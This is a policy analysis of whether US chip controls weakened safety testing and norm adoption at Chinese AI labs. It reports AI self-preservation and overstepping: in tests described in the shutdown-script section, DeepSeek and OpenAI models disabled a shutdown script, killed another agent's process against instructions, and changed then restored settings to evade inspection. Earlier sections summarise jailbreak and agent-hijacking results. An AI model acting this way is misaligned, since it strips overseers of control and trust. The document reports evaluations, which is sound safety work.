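A developer cannot recall open weights, so testing can prevent harm only if it happens before publication. Critics suspect that a laboratory short of chips uses most of them to make its models more capable and few to check whether they are dangerous. This is plausible, because both kinds of work share the compute left after a laboratory serves its customers. But a chip shortage explains poor testing only if testing needs a lot of compute.

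### What safety testing costs

In the simplest kind of test, the tester puts a list of dangerous requests to the model and grades the answers. Running one token through a model takes about two floating-point operations per active parameter. Suppose there are 10,000 requests and the model processes 10,000 tokens for each, which is generous. For a model like V3, with 37 billion active parameters, the whole suite takes

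2 × (37 × 10^9) × (10,000 × 10,000) ≈ 7 × 10^18 FLOP,

or roughly two millionths of V3's training compute. Chips usually run less efficiently when they answer questions than when they train a model, but at 10% of peak speed the work would still take only about 21 H800-hours. If the shortage made each chip-hour worth ten times the $2 rent that DeepSeek assumed, the suite would cost the company about $400 in lost research. An outsider would pay at most $348 for the same number of tokens at V4 Pro's list price of $3.48 per million output tokens, which CAISI (2026) quotes. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models.

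Testing agents, which use software tools to work through long tasks, takes far more tokens. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave Moonshot's model ten attempts to break into a simulated company network. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the same number as the entire suite of 10,000 requests. The table applies such figures to a model of V3's size.

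| Safety work | Compute (FLOP) | Share of V3's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 requests, 10,000 tokens each | 7 × 10^18 | 0.0002% |
| The same suite run 1,000 times, with different attacks and model versions | 7 × 10^21 | 0.2% |
| One attempt at a long agent task, 100 million tokens | 7 × 10^18 | 0.0002% |
| 100 such tasks, ten attempts each | 7 × 10^21 | 0.2% |
| Interpretability tools, at 15% of training compute | 5 × 10^23 | 15% |

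The figures for agents are probably too high, because an agent repeatedly rereads its earlier work and the server can reuse most of those calculations. Even at those figures, a thousand long attempts would occupy DeepSeek's 2,048-chip cluster for only about ten hours at 10% of peak speed. A laboratory could spare the cluster for that long before a major release, though it might not want to do so for every experimental version.

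The last row is different because a laboratory short of chips might well do without interpretability tools, which help researchers work out which calculations inside a model produce its behaviour. Google DeepMind reported that Gemma Scope, a set of these tools for its small Gemma 2 models, took about 15% of the compute used to train the version with 9 billion parameters. At the same ratio, comparable tools for V3 would have taken the cluster more than a week.

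Some safeguards also use compute every time a customer sends a request. Anthropic's first published design for a filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, added about 24% to the compute needed to serve users. A later design reduced this to about 1%. A chip shortage might have discouraged a laboratory from using the first filter, but probably not the second. Teaching a model to refuse also takes fairly little compute. All of V3's post-training, which includes refusal training, took 5,000 of its 2.8 million chip-hours.

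Much of the remaining cost of safety testing is skilled labour. Someone has to build the simulated network, write useful questions about pathogens, and judge whether an answer would really help an attacker. A small company short of chips may assign its best engineers to saving compute instead of testing, so scarcity could reduce testing even though the tests need few chips.

### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

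The first outside results for DeepSeek's R1 were very poor. In early 2025, researchers at Cisco, the American networking company, tried 50 harmful prompts with an automated jailbreak, and R1 blocked none of them. The test cost less than $50. GPT-4o blocked 14% of the prompts, Google's Gemini blocked 36%, and Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from a company with plenty of chips, blocked 4%. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that GPT-4o blocked 86% and Gemini 64%, but those figures are the share of attacks that succeeded.

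CSIS attributes R1's weakness to the Chinese Communist Party's desire to have competitive models as fast as possible. That pressure could exist without a chip shortage, and it cannot explain Llama's result.

In September 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and V3.1 against four American models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

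CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads during a task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's hosted service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. The results therefore apply to anyone who downloads the model, but don't reflect any filters DeepSeek uses on its own servers.

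CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". That makes outside confirmation useful, and later tests by Chinese groups provide some.

CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro places the model about eight months behind the American frontier and covers its cost, but gives no results on safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 may be more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.2 complied with few of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and none of the public hijacking attacks against it succeeded.

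The same model refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent such work either. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. In these safeguard tests, the American models ran with the filters that ordinary customers encounter, while the Chinese models ran without filters, as they would on a user's own machine. The gap therefore reflects how each laboratory released its model as well as how well it trained the model to refuse.

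GLM-5.2's results count against the claim that the worst chip shortages lead to the weakest safeguards. Its developer, Z.ai, had only $105 million in revenue in 2025. If GLM-5.2 resists attack better than the models of DeepSeek and Moonshot, two other start-ups short of chips, the difference probably comes from choices in training.

Outsiders have published less about Qwen. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes tests by Neo Research of "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old jailbreak that tells a model to ignore its safety training. It worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Alibaba has far more chips than DeepSeek, so the Qwen result fits the scarcity explanation, but the jailbreak also failed on Kimi, and Moonshot does not have Alibaba's resources. These results also come from a single old prompt, which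 is a very narrow test.

In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, tested the safety of 15 models used for coding. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four came from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. The ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) that CAICT rated two models high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". CAICT did not name most of the models in its results. But only four of the 15 did better than medium, so at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been rated medium- or high-risk, despite Alibaba's larger supply of chips.

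The most complete test of a DeepSeek model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek paid Concordia, a Beijing consultancy, to examine the August version of V4 Pro for risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of human control. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no power to change or block the findings. V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under jailbreaks that adapted to its answers. Added guardrails improved resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

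Concordia also found that V4 Pro had become substantially safer since its April version, and that with guardrails it did at least as well as comparable open-weight models. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas, which reduces the harm that weak safeguards can do. DeepSeek made the model safer within four months, while chips were still scarce, so the shortage did not make the April version's weaknesses inevitable.

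### Models that disable a shutdown script

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* describes the evaluation that attracted the most attention. Fangcun gave the model a series of maths tasks in a simulated Linux computer and warned it that starting the next task would trigger a script to shut it down. The model could accept the shutdown or alter the script and continue.

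The model disabled the script in 39% of trials when it received only the warning, and in 2.56% when it was also explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The second figure matches one failure in 39 trials, or two in 78, so it may rest on very few cases. The difference suggests that the model usually obeyed a clear instruction, but without one often treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its task.

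The model disobeyed more clearly in some of Fangcun's other tests. It stopped another agent's program to free memory, although its instructions forbade this. In other trials it changed the computer's settings to get around a restriction and then restored them, so an inspection after the task might have found nothing wrong. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model nevertheless did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones on blackmail and dangerous tools.

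Concordia found a similar figure for V4 Pro, which rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Both groups warn that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, so their behaviour in ordinary use could be better or worse.

OpenAI, which has abundant compute, had the same problem earlier. In May 2025 Palisade Research, an American safety group, gave OpenAI's o3 very similar maths problems. When not instructed to allow shutdown, o3 prevented it in 79 of 100 runs, according to The Hans India's *AI Shutdown Failure*. Palisade suspected the cause was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and may unintentionally reward it for getting round obstacles. The tests differ too much to rank the models, and o3 is now old, but its result makes a chip shortage an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek's.

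Fangcun received no money, free compute or special access from DeepSeek and ran its tests through the public programming interface between 4 and 25 October. The model came out on 17 October, so the earlier tests were presumably of older models. DeepSeek could have run the same 34 evaluations before release with a tiny fraction of its chips, and it may have done so without publishing the results.

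### What the laboratories disclosed

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but did not publish a proper safety evaluation of it until September, when the paper on the model appeared in *Nature*. The company rated R1 about as safe as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and safer with the filter on its hosted service. It acknowledged that jailbreaks could get the model to produce dangerous content and that users could remove a public model's protections with further training. The results would have been more useful at release, when people began downloading the weights, and DeepSeek did not need more chips to write them up sooner.

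That same month the South China Morning Post reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models for "frontier risks" such as self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results. If the report is right, DeepSeek had enough compute to run such tests but did not disclose them, so its public record wrongly suggested that it ran none.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores how much AI developers disclose, is also critical of DeepSeek. The company earned only four of the index's first 15 points, all of which concern training data. It named no web crawler or licensed sources and disclosed no terms for the people who label data. Two of the four points were for explaining how it generated synthetic data, and Stanford credits the *Nature* paper with clarifying which models DeepSeek used for this.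 DeepSeek may have added that information because the journal required it. None of these disclosures takes noticeable compute.

The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F in its summer 2026 index, which relied largely on public material and predates the Concordia assessment. Outside testing has become more common among Chinese developers since then. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reports that Tencent worked with Fangcun and the Israeli-American start-up Alice to review its Hy4 model, and that Z.ai worked with Concordia in September. DeepSeek went further in its December 2026 policy, promising to test every model intended for open release without the guardrails of its hosted service, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026).

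Chinese laboratories began testing more in a year when DeepSeek's founder reportedly expected the chip shortage to last about three more years. If scarcity had been what stopped them from testing, the increase should have come when supplies improved. New funding better explains the timing at DeepSeek, which closed its first outside funding round in June. Stronger models and worried customers are equally plausible reasons for the increase.

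### Distillation

Scarcity could also weaken safeguards by encouraging distillation. A laboratory that lacks the chips to run many experiments may train its model on a competitor's outputs instead. Since January 2025, OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fake accounts to hold some 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, although the Israeli news site Ynet reported that it had accused DeepSeek of millions. Anthropic argued that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

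DeepSeek's fullest reply concerns V3's base model, the version that exists before post-training. Stanford CRFM quotes the company as saying that it used only ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not deliberately include synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of this training. This could well be true, since the web contains a lot of such text. But the reply does not cover everything done in post-training, where a developer would benefit most from another model's answers. It also predates Anthropic's accusation.

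Whether a distilled model keeps its teacher's refusals depends mainly on what the developer asks the teacher. Questions about mathematics and programming rarely prompt refusals, so a student trained only on the answers to such questions learns to solve problems but sees few refusals. If the developer also asks for help with weapons, the student can learn the teacher's refusals too, unless the developer removes them from the training data. Further training can also weaken refusals that a model already has. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on harmless examples made both more likely to answer harmful requests.

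A model trained on another model's answers cannot copy all of the original's safeguards, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI also run filters on their servers, separate from the model itself. When a filter blocks an answer, that answer is simply missing from the new model's training data.

A model trained on another model's outputs may not learn to do what that model refuses to do, however. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's model is so much weaker at cyberattacks than the leading US models. Kimi K3 failed to reach arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, in any of 41 tasks, while the best models reached it in 20 on average. If Moonshot trained on the outputs of models that refuse advanced cyber work, it would have had few examples of that work to copy. This is conjecture, because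 a general lag in capability would also explain the gap.

Chip denial makes distillation more attractive, but a latecomer with plenty of chips would also be tempted by a cheap way to catch up. A developer can still add refusals to a distilled model through post-training, which costs relatively little. If the model refuses too few harmful requests, its developer either did not try hard enough to correct this or did not test for it.

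### Developers with enough chips

Comparing Chinese laboratories with American developers of open-weight models helps to separate the effects of scarcity from those of open release. NIST reports that American models answered 8% of requests under jailbreak, but does not specify which models that figure covers. If it is a simple average of all four American models tested, the open-weight gpt-oss answered at most 32%, even if the others answered none. That would still be far below R1-0528's 94%. An open-weight model can therefore resist ordinary jailbreaks fairly well.

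OpenAI also ran a more demanding test before it released gpt-oss. It trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. This is the most relevant test for a model that anyone can modify. It requires training runs as well as prompts, so a shortage of chips gives a laboratory a reason to skip it or do it less thoroughly.

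But OpenAI has more experience and safety staff than DeepSeek as well as more chips, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity. Meta and xAI are more useful comparisons. Meta had ample chips, money and staff, yet Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. xAI is as young as DeepSeek but well supplied with chips, and it received the same F. Both cases suggest that a company with abundant compute will neglect safety if its leaders give it low priority. Mistral scored lower still, so youth or limited staff may matter too.

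Chinese law did little to change those priorities. In an interview cited by ChinAI, Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan describes rules that do not require regular red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses. The system relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

Chip denial probably reduced the most compute-intensive safety work at the start-ups, such as interpretability research and pre-release attempts to train a model to be dangerous. It may also have drawn engineers away from safety. But it does little to explain R1's failure to block simple jailbreaks, the eight-month delay in publishing R1's safety evaluation, or DeepSeek's silence about its frontier-risk tests. Even with unlimited chips, DeepSeek would probably have released R1 with much the same safeguards in January 2025, when it was a young company in a hurry and no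 law required more.

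## Whether chip denial reduced engagement with international safety norms

Chip denial could also affect safety if US hostility makes Chinese companies less interested in Western safety norms or limits their access to the forums where governments and companies agree on them. This could happen even if chip denial took no chips away from testing. A laboratory can engage with these norms by taking part in forums led by Western governments, adopting the content of the norms in its own rules, or publishing evidence that it complies. It may do one of these without the others, such as copying rules from summits it avoids or signing pledges without publishing evidence of compliance.

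### Zhipu before and after its listing

Zhipu, now Z.ai, is the most useful single case because it joined a Western-led agreement and was later added to a US blacklist. It was the only Chinese company among the 16 that accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks, with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so a lack of invitations probably does not explain why the others did not join.

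In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List over alleged military ties. Suppliers then needed a licence to send it American goods, software or technology. Zhipu had pledged in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which came a few weeks after the listing, but it did not do so. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in late 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the pledge, and Zhipu does not seem to have published a framework since.

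The timing is consistent with the listing having pushed Zhipu away, but Zhipu had already had eight months to write a framework. Its listing also cannot explain why other Chinese companies that had joined by then missed the deadline. AI Frontiers calls compliance patchy worldwide, and several non-Chinese signatories have no framework among the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored.

Zhipu did not turn away from safety norms after the listing. The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations* describes a company that sought customers in South-East Asia and the Middle East and presented itself as following international safety standards. That may have been mostly marketing, but the company's conduct in August 2026 is better evidence. Zhipu (Z.ai) held back the weights of GLM-5.3, a model it advertised for its skill in cyber defence, while it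 ran security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

Z.ai said it had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the results of that training but not the screening or monitoring systems.

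Z.ai's record on publication is less consistent. It published a list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it and announced that future findings would go through state databases. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* attributes the change to Beijing's rules on how companies disclose vulnerabilities. American export controls had no obvious role in it.

### The Chinese industry's own pledges

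In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance is an industry body guided by China's industry ministry. The signatories included Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu, ByteDance's cloud company and DeepSeek, which appears in the English list as "DeepQuest". Moonshot did not sign.

The companies promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose their models' limits, and do safety research. Singer found that some of the wording matched the Seoul text exactly and concluded that Seoul had probably inspired the promises. He sees a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an idea before it accepts the international one. In 2023, for example, Beijing announced its own initiative on AI governance two weeks before it signed the British-led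 Bletchley Declaration.

However, the Chinese text lacks the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments. It asks companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines" but not to name capabilities that would make them stop. For large models, it prioritizes tests of general understanding, reasoning and performance in fields such as medicine, finance and law. A company could run all of those tests without checking whether its model can help make a pathogen. Singer suggests a reason unrelated to chips, which is that Beijing did not want to seem to overregulate after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

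China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects to Singer's talk of consensus. It argues that the Communist Party's political goals limit what companies and scientists can do, and that some of what the state means by safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. This is a good reason not to assume that people who use the same safety terms share the same norms. The objection is weaker against specific technical promises, such as testing a model before release.

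The list of signatories also allows a rough check on whether companies under tighter US restrictions engaged less. Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek had been on the Entity List since 2019 and all four signed, so a US listing was not enough to keep a company from accepting some of the content. Nor was a listing necessary to keep a company out of a Western forum, since Alibaba and Tencent were not on the list and had stayed out of Seoul.

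The industry renewed the pledges in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), China's main annual AI gathering, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek was absent from this second round, according to AI Frontiers. Its absence was a loss of engagement, but the event was a Chinese one in Shanghai, and no US rule prevented DeepSeek from taking part.

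### Shanghai's framework and Concordia's monitoring

The most detailed Chinese adoption of international norms in 2025 came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed, non-commercial institute that trains its own models. It published a risk framework with Concordia during the same conference, along with test results. The framework uses "red lines" for outcomes that a developer must not allow and "yellow lines" as early warnings. To decide where a model stands, the tester considers the environment it will run in, who or what could cause harm, and which capabilities would make that harm possible.

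The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion. They also covered several ways people might lose control of a model: strategic deception, unsupervised AI research, self-replication and collusion between models. The testing goes well beyond the domestic pledges and is close in substance to the Seoul commitments.

The framework binds nobody else, though. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo finds little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand access to DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models before release, or that the laboratory's findings affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also builds models that compete with those companies' models.

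Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that its monitoring programme found improved safeguards against misuse in early 2026, but no progress in protection against loss of control. By August 2026, the programme's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. ByteDance set up a new safety department that autumn. Chinese developers seem to have been adding protections while their models became more dangerous.

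### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek went further than any of the domestic pledges by publishing a summary of its policy on "systemic risk" in early December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) lists four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek rates a model separately in each area, so a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at biology can still face the stricter rules. It also assesses downloadable weights separately from its own website and API service.

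ITHome gives the conditions for each of the three tiers.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, explicit approval, a test without guardrails, and consideration of a staged release |
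| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis; no publication unless DeepSeek can show a sufficient safety margin below its red lines and records this internally |

The test without guardrails examines the model as a downloader would run it, without the filters on DeepSeek's servers. TechNode says every candidate for open release must take this test, while ITHome lists it only at L2. Most releases will probably fall at L1, so under ITHome's version they would not need the test. Even TechNode's version may be less demanding than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, which also covered retrained copies.

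A safety margin is the distance between the risk that remains after mitigation and the level DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If its red line were a model that lets a novice complete 50% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure, a test result of 45%, with an error of ten points either way, would be below the line but leave too small a margin. A result of 20% would probably leave enough. At L3, the burden of proof is on those who want to publish, which is a real change for a company that had released the weights of every main model since V2. But the record L3 requires is internal, so outsiders will see DeepSeek's decision but may never see the evidence for it.

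### A threshold that moves

The tiers compare a model with its rivals and not with a fixed level of danger. For one risk area, let c be the capability of DeepSeek's new model, O that of the strongest open-weight model and F that of the best model of any kind. The tiers are then

L1: c < O  L2: O ≤ c < F  L3: c ≥ F.

Suppose a DeepSeek model has a c of 70 on some scale, while O is 60 and F is 90. The model is in L2, so DeepSeek has to complete a red-line analysis before publishing it. If a competitor then releases weights that score 75, O rises to 75 and the unchanged DeepSeek model drops to L1, so DeepSeek can publish it without the analysis. O never falls, because nobody can recall published weights. DeepSeek's own releases also raise O, so once the company has published a model at 70, its next model at 69 is in L1.

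The rationale is that a weaker model adds little risk when attackers can already download a stronger one. That is often right, but a model that scores slightly lower can still be more useful to an attacker if it costs a tenth as much to run or is less likely to refuse harmful requests. This exception matters in practice because DeepSeek specialises in cheap models.

The larger problem is that L1 requires no red-line analysis. If the red line in the example is at 72, the competitor's release at 75 has already crossed it. A DeepSeek model at 74 would cross it too, but the policy would still let DeepSeek publish it. The least careful developer of open-weight models can therefore set the level up to which DeepSeek can release models without this analysis. If Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai adopted the same rule, each would check only the models that moved the open frontier, and one developer outside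 the arrangement could raise that level for all of them.

The upper boundary moves in the same way. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger closed model, F rises, and a DeepSeek model can fall from L3 to L2, where DeepSeek no longer has to show a safety margin but still has to complete the red-line analysis.

The policy would apparently not have restrained V4 Pro, DeepSeek's latest large model. In every risk area Concordia tested, V4 Pro was less capable than the best open-weight models, and those areas match the four in the policy. The model would have been in L1. The policy could still matter, since it is meant to control later and stronger models, but no one has yet had to make a difficult decision under it.

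### What Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba did

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning exercises while keeping general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. Filtering the data is one of the few safeguards that a user cannot switch off, although someone with enough data and computing power could train the skills back in.

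Moonshot slowed the growth of cyber capability in its open models but did not stop it, since even the filtered model did better on the test than its predecessor. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If "absolute" includes closed models, this aim is looser than DeepSeek's rule, because it would let Moonshot publish weights far better at hacking than any others available for download. Such a release would also raise DeepSeek's L1 ceiling.

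Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would reach the point where they could cause real harm. Alibaba also reduced the offensive ability of its newest models, according to Ding and Anderson. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed as well, but its reasons may have been commercial. That decision is therefore weaker evidence of a safety norm than Moonshot's filtering, which made a product worse at something some customers want.

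### Stronger models, Beijing and Brussels

Chinese laboratories adopted many more safety measures in 2026 than in 2023, and nearly all of the measures that go beyond general promises date from the second half of 2026. The chip controls did not tighten steadily, but the laboratories had less access to American chips in 2026 than in 2023. If chip denial had reduced their interest in safety norms, they should have adopted fewer measures as the controls accumulated. DeepSeek's policy appeared about two weeks after the rule on rented compute took effect, which is too soon for the rule to have prompted it.

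Stronger models are one plausible cause. In July 2026 Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* predicted that China would reach dangerous capabilities within about six months and would then face the same incentives as the United States. Most of the measures that followed concern cyberattacks, where recent models had advanced most visibly. American companies with plenty of chips behaved similarly, as one would expect if capability, more than chip supply, prompts developers to hold back. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, out of general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work.

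Chinese regulation is harder to separate from capability, because Beijing was reacting to the same models. For years it focused mainly on political and social content. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, describes many tests that companies must run and submit, nearly all of them about such content. In 2023 some companies delayed releases for three to six months while regulators worked out the rules. A laboratory that assigns its compliance staff to censorship has fewer people for biology or cyber tests, but it is also used to testing before release, and the state can redirect that testing.

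There are signs that Beijing has begun to address the risks of advanced AI. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* reports that Xi's speech at the conference in July 2026 contained his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically, though it says he probably did not mean exactly what Western alignment researchers mean by the term. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cites reports that the commerce ministry had discussed export controls on models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In September, China's main AI standards body issued the third version of its safety framework, and the country's AI regulator warned of loss of control and of AI's use in biology. In early November, the state planning agency said it was speeding up work on new safety standards.

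This sequence strongly suggests that Chinese regulation influenced Z.ai in August and Alibaba and Tencent in November. Moonshot's case is less clear. It announced the filtered K3.1 Pro about a week after the commerce ministry published its draft ban on exporting certain hacking tools. Preparing the data and training a model of that size takes months, so Moonshot must have decided to filter before the draft was published, though it may have heard that the ban was coming. DeepSeek has its own reason to listen to Beijing, since it is now partly state-owned, according to Alvin Wang Graylin, Triolo's co-author. DeepSeek published an earlier account of its training data and its models' risks while Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry, as Chow notes in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*.

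The form of DeepSeek's December policy, however, looks European. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" as the general term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. DeepSeek notes that both "systemic" and "frontier" are in use, and adopts "systemic" for all such risks. The Shanghai framework instead treats systemic risk as one category beside misuse and loss of control. The EU's code of practice of July 2025, which explains how developers can comply with the Act, singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's four areas are almost the same. The code also requires a safety margin and allows a developer to publish its framework in summary form.

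DeepSeek had practical reasons to prepare for the EU AI Act. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk and does not qualify for the exemptions for open-source models. V4-Pro used an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training, just below that threshold, and DeepSeek's next large model will almost certainly exceed it. Graylin also reports that Chinese laboratories earn little from text models at home and depend increasingly on foreign demand, which makes the European market worth some compliance work.

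METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, offered translations of a sample framework based on the EU code, including one in Chinese. The August 2025 version requires developers to protect unreleased weights from theft only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model already on the market (METR, 2025). DeepSeek's L1 uses similar logic, but applies it to the weightier decision of whether to publish a model. Protecting a model from thieves makes little sense if they can download a better one, but publishing it gives everyone another copy and another price. METR's framework also provides for independent assessments, deadlines for reporting serious incidents and a yearly review. Neither TechNode nor ITHome reports comparable promises from DeepSeek.

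This evidence does not prove that DeepSeek copied the European code, and its red lines could just as easily have come from Shanghai. But if European law shaped the policy, a Chinese laboratory adopted a Western norm without joining a Western forum. Chip denial did not prevent that, and may have slightly encouraged it by making European customers more valuable to companies that could not count on American goodwill.

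### The case that listings closed channels

The best evidence for the opposing view comes from Graylin's conversations at WAIC in July 2026. Several Chinese contacts named export controls and Entity Listings as their main grievance with Washington, ahead of tariffs, and most often asked for companies to be removed from US lists. They were willing to cooperate on safety but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement. Some argued that if Washington cared about safety it would let them have more chips, because laboratories short of resources cut corners.

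These people want the restrictions lifted, and appealing to safety is a good way to ask an American visitor for chips. Their argument is also weak because most dangerous-capability tests need little compute. The distrust is more believable, since they gain nothing by inventing it and Washington had changed its chip rules repeatedly. However, Graylin and colleagues also report that Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as a matter of obeying the government, and that loss of control barely figures among their priorities. This weakens the case that chip denial reduced engagement, because a laboratory with that attitude would have had little to contribute to a Western safety forum even if Washington had never listed it.

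An Entity Listing can discourage others from talking to a company, even though it does not forbid the company to attend meetings. After the US listed Huawei in 2019, American engineers were unsure whether they could legally discuss technical details with its staff in standards bodies, and BIS had to issue a rule in 2020 to say that they could. An American researcher who wanted to share an unpublished test for bioweapons knowledge with Z.ai might have the same doubt today. Published research is exempt, so the problem affects the material that safety researchers prefer to keep private.

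Governments have also left China out of some forums. When the United States convened an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, China was not among the ten members. It had no national institute at the time. Three months later, Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), describes itself as China's counterpart to the institutes in other countries. The launch came around the time of the Paris summit and weeks after Zhipu's listing, which does not suggest a withdrawal from Western forums. In July 2026, the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and other prominent foreign researchers spoke at Concordia's safety forum in Shanghai.

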